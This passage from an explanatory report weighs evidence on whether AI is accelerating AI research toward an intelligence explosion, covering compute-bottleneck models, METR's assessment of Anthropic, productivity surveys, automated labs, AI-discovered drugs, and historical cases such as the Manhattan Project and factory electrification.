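David Chalmers, who imagined replacing neurons with chips, gave the best-known philosophical version of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

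Each premise holds only if no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle intervenes. Chalmers had in mind centuries for the first premise and decades for the others.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers acknowledged that diminishing returns could make the thesis false. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, even an endless series of machines would never exceed the first designer's intelligence by more than about 21%.

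In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs very good evidence, and that its defenders have not given nearly enough. He also argues that several considerations count against it. Good ideas become harder to find, one component that nobody can improve may hold back a whole system, and hardware faces physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

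For the claim about ideas, Thorstad relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

These figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they appear, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas rules one out only if it rises faster than the supply of research. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, so λ is about five times β in the model. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, chips would have improved faster and faster even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the economy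 as a whole, λ is only about a third of β, so growth would have slowed even with the same feedback.

Thorstad's point about performance is more damaging. Doubling the number of transistors or the quality of software may produce much less than a doubling of useful research, in which case λ must be much larger than β.

Even the premise that ideas get harder to find is open to dispute. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study that used more than four decades of data on American firms and found that, if anything, they were getting more ideas per dollar of research spending. The study uses patents as one measure of ideas, though, and a patent can cover a trivial improvement.

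### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

So far, R has been a single quantity. In practice, it combines research labour, human or artificial, with compute for experiments. Suppose that the two combine through the CES formula from the growth models, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5. Better software multiplies the labour, but the number of useful experiments stays the same. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the values that produced an explosion above, the growth rate changes as follows:

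| Software quality S | Growth rate if labour is the only input | Growth rate with fixed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 0.13 |

As in the growth example, research effort can't exceed twice its starting level, and progress slows from the very first doubling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the general conditions for an explosion with a fixed amount of compute:

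- If labour and compute are substitutes (σ above 1), λ has to exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight in the formula has to exceed β.
- If they are complements (σ below 1), β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find.

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers working alone would then already be enough for an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over this period. If a company responds by using much more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

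The second method counts experiments at close to the size of the company's largest models, because researchers may learn little from testing a 2019 model about one that takes a thousand times as much compute to train. The price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so much. This method gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

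The two methods therefore give opposite answers about whether fixed compute would stop an explosion. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second method therefore assumes that every company had enough compute for the same number of full-sized experiments every year, although the method is meant to study that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A different ratio would not be a problem if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

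Tom Davidson had already answered the general objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argued that better researchers would get more out of the same chips by testing ideas on small models, stopping failed runs early and making fewer mistakes. He also doubted that estimates of σ from ordinary industries apply to such an extreme case, since a low σ implies that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make progress only a few times faster. As models have grown, companies have been able to run fewer full-size experiments, yet software has kept improving.

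The last argument is the strongest because it rests on past events. If full-sized experiments were a strict bottleneck, progress should have slowed. But companies hired many more researchers over the same period, so the extra labour may have compensated for some of the missing experiments.

Small experiments may also miss improvements that work only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better methods reduced the compute needed for the main stage of training by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. If many improvements are like this, researchers with a fixed number of chips can neither find nor use them. But researchers may have found such methods only because their employers kept buying chips, and a company that couldn't buy more would look for methods that suit small models. A long chip shortage would test this, but so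 far compute has kept growing.

The economist Noah Smith reports on his blog Noahpinion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, because in both fields a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel estimates that one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. In the example above, with σ at 0.5 and compute fixed, 50 times as much labour would almost double research effort. Testing a new way to train a large model requires training one, which takes far more compute than running a proof checker on a laptop.

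### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In outline:

1. Software quality and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. So to keep up the pace, effort has had to double whenever software quality doubled.
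2. A doubling of software quality adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, if it helps as much as a doubling of training compute.
3. AI would therefore have to double research effort for every 4.5 points of improvement, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was unclear. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

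The conclusion depends heavily on the first step. A more recent estimate in the same paper says that software as a whole improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. A lower estimate of the productivity gain has the opposite effect. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the typical respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Over 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point. (Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.)

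The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post for Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply that it would have to be a bit less than twice as strong, but with the answers from METR's survey this rises to between 3.5 and 7 times. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from how far one believes Anthropic's staff.

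Naam's most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were those that would take a person about 15 minutes, and this limit was no higher in July than over the whole period since January. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart showing that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

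Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at money instead of tasks and found, according to Noahpinion, that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but in the simple model it shows only that β is positive. Ideas also got harder to find in chip design, where λ was about five times as large as β.

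An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, shows diminishing returns more directly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. They seem to have made the easy improvements and then run out. The result comes from a single run, and newer agents may get further.

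### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They scored models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, including some that Anthropic has not released.

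The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports an estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

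METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a judgment by people who saw the data, not a calculated figure.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's account. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. He uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew at the same rate, labour would account for only 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share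 is below half.

His objection matters most for forecasts that hold compute fixed. If the question is only whether progress would have been slower without AI, it is reasonable to credit AI with the extra compute too, provided the company bought it because its AI systems could use it.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

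METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is some evidence against the view that experiments will soon become a hard limit on progress. It is weaker evidence about whether progress could accelerate with fixed compute, because Anthropic's compute was not fixed.

### Measures of productivity

Employees' estimates are the most dramatic figures and probably the least reliable. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If labour had grown twelvefold, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress about four times as fast, even without additional compute. METR measured about half that. In May 2026, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and vague questions.

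In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. Programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI than without it, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were less likely to be in the repeat trial.

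Counts of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they don't measure how useful the code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code the company's engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Using one standard formula, a METR note estimates that this would multiply a researcher's output by √8, or 2.83, if coding took half of their time before AI. The estimate assumes that each new line is as useful as an old one, which is doubtful because AI systems write long programs easily.

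OpenAI's figures measure how much it uses AI. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is strong evidence that its researchers find the models valuable, since the same chips could have run experiments. But OpenAI didn't say how large the share had become, and it could still be small if it started near zero.

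### Why the evidence conflicts

Some of these results are compatible because they address different questions. METR estimated how fast capabilities were improving while Anthropic was adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating without those additions. AI could double the speed of research and still be too weak to sustain that acceleration.

OpenAI's 15-minute limit is also compatible with a large gain in productivity, because it counts only work that needed no human help. If a researcher runs five agents and each needs two minutes of correction every 15 minutes, the researcher spends ten of every 15 minutes correcting them and gets five streams of work done. The limit matters much more for a forecast in which AI systems do research without people.

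The best ECI score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year, which is harder to reconcile with METR's result. One explanation is that this trend follows the best model from any company. If Anthropic started a year seven points behind its rivals and ended it level with them, its models would improve one and a half times as fast as the best score, gaining 21 points while the best score rose by the usual 14.

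Unreleased models are another explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. METR offered two further explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

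Steady progress may still depend partly on AI's help, because if ideas are getting harder to find, progress slows unless research effort grows. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress once, even if AI isn't speeding up AI research.

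The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and METR limited its main conclusion to such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration could stay limited to them for some time. AI systems might keep getting better at optimising software and solving mathematical problems while improving much more slowly at running a business or choosing a research direction, in which case the software could improve explosively without explosive economic growth.

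In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this a naive extrapolation. It requires each gain in capability to speed up the next by enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find and experiments becoming scarcer, and one year of faster progress at one company can't establish that.

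AI companies could measure fairly directly how much compute limits research progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI agents for the labour because they cost less than people. If teams with twice as many agents and the same number of chips made nearly twice as much progress, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

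## Trials and case records from laboratories and medicine

Biologists have used random assignment to measure how much AI helps with physical research. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

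The main question was whether participants would finish the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Four of the 77 people with language models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The models seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69% of the people with access to them succeeded at this, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

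The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have done slight harm or a lot of good, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

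These models are also out of date, and Anthropic's robot dog experiments showed how much can change in less than a year. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Experienced biologists might benefit more than beginners because they can recognise a bad answer. But the models of mid-2025 already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, so those scores poorly predicted how much beginners would achieve in the laboratory.

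### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a closed-loop laboratory, a model proposes experiments, robots rather than beginners carry them out, and the model uses the results to propose the next round.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the extracted contents of bacteria instead of living cells. The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one produced a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

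It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, loaded the machines and changed chemicals that were hard to dispense accurately. Halfway through, they switched to a better bacterial extract and a different DNA template, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

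Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous record recipe, and Ginkgo's standard reaction used smaller, fixed amounts of both. On the published figures, the cost per litre fell by about 23%, and roughly five sixths of this saving came from the extract and DNA. So GPT-5's choices mattered mainly for the higher yield, to which the better extract may also have contributed. The new recipes may need adjusting for other proteins. When the researchers tried one on twelve other proteins, it made enough of six to see with a standard test.

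Each reaction usually had to incubate for about 20 hours. If all the reactions in a round had run at the same time, the six rounds would have needed only about five days of incubation. Most of the six months therefore went on other things, such as preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems. Better planning or more robots could shorten these steps, even if the bacterial extract worked no faster.

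*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested how much a language model's choices add by comparing ways of choosing experiments across 36 sets of protein measurements. On one measure of how well a search recovered good variants, a language model in full control scored 0.391, only slightly higher than three simple fixed rules, which scored between 0.380 and 0.384.

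Earlier studies had disagreed about whether language models learn from laboratory results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this with experiments that search for genes with a particular effect. The researchers hid from some models which of their earlier choices had been successful. Models from several families did better when they could see the results, so they were using the feedback. A system that used a language model to choose the early experiments and a specialised model to choose the later ones learned even more from the results.

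### The A-Lab dispute

A laboratory can also run experiments quickly but misinterpret the results. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products by how they scattered X-rays.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and several colleagues then reviewed the products and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element would occupy its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions. Many of the supposedly new compounds looked like known materials in which elements share positions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, acknowledged that people could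 analyse the X-ray data better but maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds.

The argument was mostly about what the robots had made. An X-ray pattern may fit more than one crystal. This kind of question rarely arises in mathematics, where a program can check every line of a proof. Until software can reliably tell such crystals apart, a laboratory that works ten times as fast may also produce ten times as many samples for people to check.

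### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In the scenario Kelly criticised as thinkism, an AI solves this problem in a few hours. In a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, many predictions by the second version of AlphaFold were about as accurate as experiments.

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. To add a structure, researchers usually had to purify a protein, crystallize it and measure how the crystals scattered X-rays, which could take years. The archive's managers have used a figure of about $100,000 per structure, which would put the cost of repeating the work at about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compared related proteins from many species, using DNA sequences that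 other biologists had collected. If two parts of a protein tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded shape.

AlphaFold is therefore very good evidence that thinking can get more out of measurements, but poor evidence that it can replace them. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the archive. Better methods also mattered a great deal. On the hardest proteins in the contest, the typical score rose from just under 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, although the archive grew only modestly in between.

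Nobody knows how few structures a better system would have needed, because the archive's size reflects what biologists happened to measure. But most biological questions have no such archive. For example, researchers have no set of 170,000 new drugs with a careful record of how each one affected patients.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

Where an archive does exist, AI systems can search it much faster than people. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, a job that would take an expert weeks or months.

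A Claude agent noticed a string of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. People did all the laboratory work, other scientists have not yet reviewed the results, and nobody knows what the system does.

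A biologist at the University of Copenhagen soon disputed how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said the new finding matched the team's work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the group had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his group's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists could not see that input.

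Both accounts could be true, since two groups can find the same thing independently. Outsiders would need to inspect Anthropic's training data and records to be sure. The answer matters less for how fast agents can search a database than for whether they can recognise something important without a hint. (A team at Stanford independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.)

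The history of CRISPR also shows how much work can follow such an observation. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987, and experiments in 2007 showed that they help bacteria resist viruses. Biologists turned the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA in 2012, and regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy in 2023. Agents that noticed the repeats in an afternoon would have saved very little of those 36 years unless they had also worked out what the repeats were for.

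### Rentosertib in clinical trials

Drug development has the clearest records of how long the later steps take. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills patients an average of three to four years after diagnosis. Software from Insilico Medicine identified the protein TNIK as a possible target, then designed a molecule to block it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a process that took roughly 18 months from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that its projects now take 13 months on average to nominate a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry.

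The first trial tested safety in 78 healthy people. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the next trial, a phase 2a study that gave 71 Chinese patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start. The placebo group's average fell by 20.3 millilitres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

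The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have changed the averages considerably. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. The phase III trial will therefore follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

The first patient received a dose in September 2026. In a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator said he expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase III under favourable conditions. Insilico announced its choice of molecule in early 2021, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would come more than eight years after the software had done its main job. The whole project would have taken about ten or eleven years, near the bottom of the usual range of 10 to 15 years given in *Diffusion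 Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*.

A more effective drug could be tested on fewer patients, which would shorten recruitment. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the benefit's size, so a trial of a drug that worked twice as well might need 80 patients instead of 320. But each patient would still have to take the drug for a year if the trial measured a year's decline in lung function.

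Some diseases respond sooner. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in 16 weeks. That was over 2.5 times the rate for a competing drug, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

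Zasocitinib could become the first AI-discovered drug to win FDA approval, depending on what counts as AI-discovered. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that the drug's developers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and that no drug labelled AI-discovered had full approval by October 2026.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

One successful drug can't show whether AI improves a drug's odds of success. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 had succeeded by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average and based on even fewer molecules.

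The obvious interpretation is that AI has become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not at choosing which protein to target. A molecule can reach its target and still not help the patient if the target has little to do with the disease. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994, for instance, was tested in patients but showed limited efficacy.

Even the phase I result may overstate the software's contribution. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Zasocitinib fits this description, since the drug it beat acts on the same protein. Rentosertib's phase III trial is a better test of whether AI can find new targets, because that drug doesn't fit the description. A fair comparison would match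 AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs for similar targets, but the sample is still too small to do this well.

### Faster discovery and better candidates

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test. Instant discovery would make development only about 1.43 times as fast, because the trials would still take seven of the original ten years.

Now suppose that AI doesn't change the timetable but finds better candidates, so that 30% of those that enter trials are approved instead of 10%. Companies that test 100 candidates would then get 30 drugs instead of 10 from the same trials, with the same number of patients and doctors.

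| What AI changes | Years to develop a drug | Drugs from 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 7 | 10 |
| Success rate triples | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 7 | 30 |

A higher success rate also saves money. According to ProMarket, a new drug costs roughly $2.6 billion, mostly because of trials and the failures within them, though other estimates are much lower. At a 10% success rate, revenue from each approved drug has to cover nine failures, compared with slightly more than two at 30%.

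Better drug candidates can shorten the wait for a treatment for a particular disease. If five companies each test a drug and their chances are independent, raising each drug's success rate from 10% to 30% raises the probability that at least one works from 41% to 83%. Patients are much less likely to wait for a second round of trials.

Tripling the success rate is a demanding assumption, though, because safer molecules alone would not achieve it. If about half of ordinary candidates pass phase I and 10% eventually win approval, those that pass have a 20% chance of getting through the remaining stages. Raising the phase I rate to 87.5%, as in the sample of 24, would raise overall success to only 17.5%. To reach 30%, the chance of getting through the later stages would also have to rise from 20% to about 34%, and the phase II results so far show no such improvement.

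## The record of firms, industries and institutions

Most products don't need a clinical trial, but firms have often waited decades to benefit from a new technology. Two historical cases suggest how long such delays last and what ends them. The American government took about three years to turn new physics into a weapon in the Manhattan Project, while American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity.

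### What the atomic bomb cost

The atomic bomb looks like the clearest example of intelligence turning into power, because a few hundred famous physicists changed the balance of the world. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows where the money went up to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mostly uranium enrichment | 63% |
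| Hanford, plutonium production | 21% |
| Uranium and other raw materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | 3% |

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion, or $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Wellerstein concludes that some 80% of this paid for the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. He thinks German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to a bomb because it never built the industry needed to make one.

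Los Alamos's 4% share of the project's cost is a poor measure of what its scientists contributed, because something can cost little and still be essential. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. Much of the project's thinking also happened outside Los Alamos. Chemists and engineers had to work out how to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and the cost of Oak Ridge includes some of that work.

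Better thinking could have saved the Manhattan Project a lot of money. The project built heavy water plants only as insurance, in case the graphite in Hanford's reactors didn't work. Hanford supplied the plutonium for two of the three bombs that exploded in 1945. If planners had known from the start that plutonium would work, they could have skipped the enrichment plants, which took more than half the budget. But they would still have had to build Hanford. Construction began there in 1943, and the site delivered its first plutonium in early 1945.

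A better design could also save material. Wellerstein mentions in a reply to a reader that Oppenheimer suggested, after the first test, using the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb to make several bombs of a more efficient design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible.

The Manhattan Project therefore supports the weak form of the resource claim and counts against the strong one. It gives more support to the institution claim, because the project moved quickly under conditions that few products designed by AI will have. Groves took charge in September 1942 and the first test was in July 1945, when the government was at war and willing to seize land and spend in secret.

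### Why factories waited for electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1929 the share was nearly 80%.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners at first added electric motors to this arrangement, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to hold up the shafts.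 They could also change one department without stopping the whole factory.

Getting these gains usually meant building a new factory, and David and Wright think firms waited mainly because it didn't pay to replace old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $10,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $7,000 a year to run and $60,000 to build. At 6% interest, the new building costs $3,600 a year, more than the $3,000 it saves. But when the steam factory wears out and replacing it would cost $50,000, going electric costs only an extra $10,000, or $600 a year, and still saves $3,000 a year.

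For about thirty years, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Then, between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright don't attribute this acceleration to electricity alone. Power had become cheaper, partly because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe had also raised wages, which changed how employers hired and used their workers.

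Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) question whether the long delay was inevitable in *Powering Up Productivity*. Early on, sending electricity over long distances was impossible or too expensive, so factories near hydroelectric plants had an advantage, and industries that used a lot of energy had the most to gain. In a 2024 revision, they take the gap between energy-intensive and other industries in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and compare it with the same gap in counties farther away.

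Near hydropower, output per worker was growing faster in energy-hungry industries by 1900. By 1920 the difference in growth between an energy-hungry industry and one that used little energy was about 10%. Factories also changed their equipment and the mix of skills they hired within ten years of electricity's arrival. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay for the country as a whole, even though the gains came quickly where electricity was cheap.

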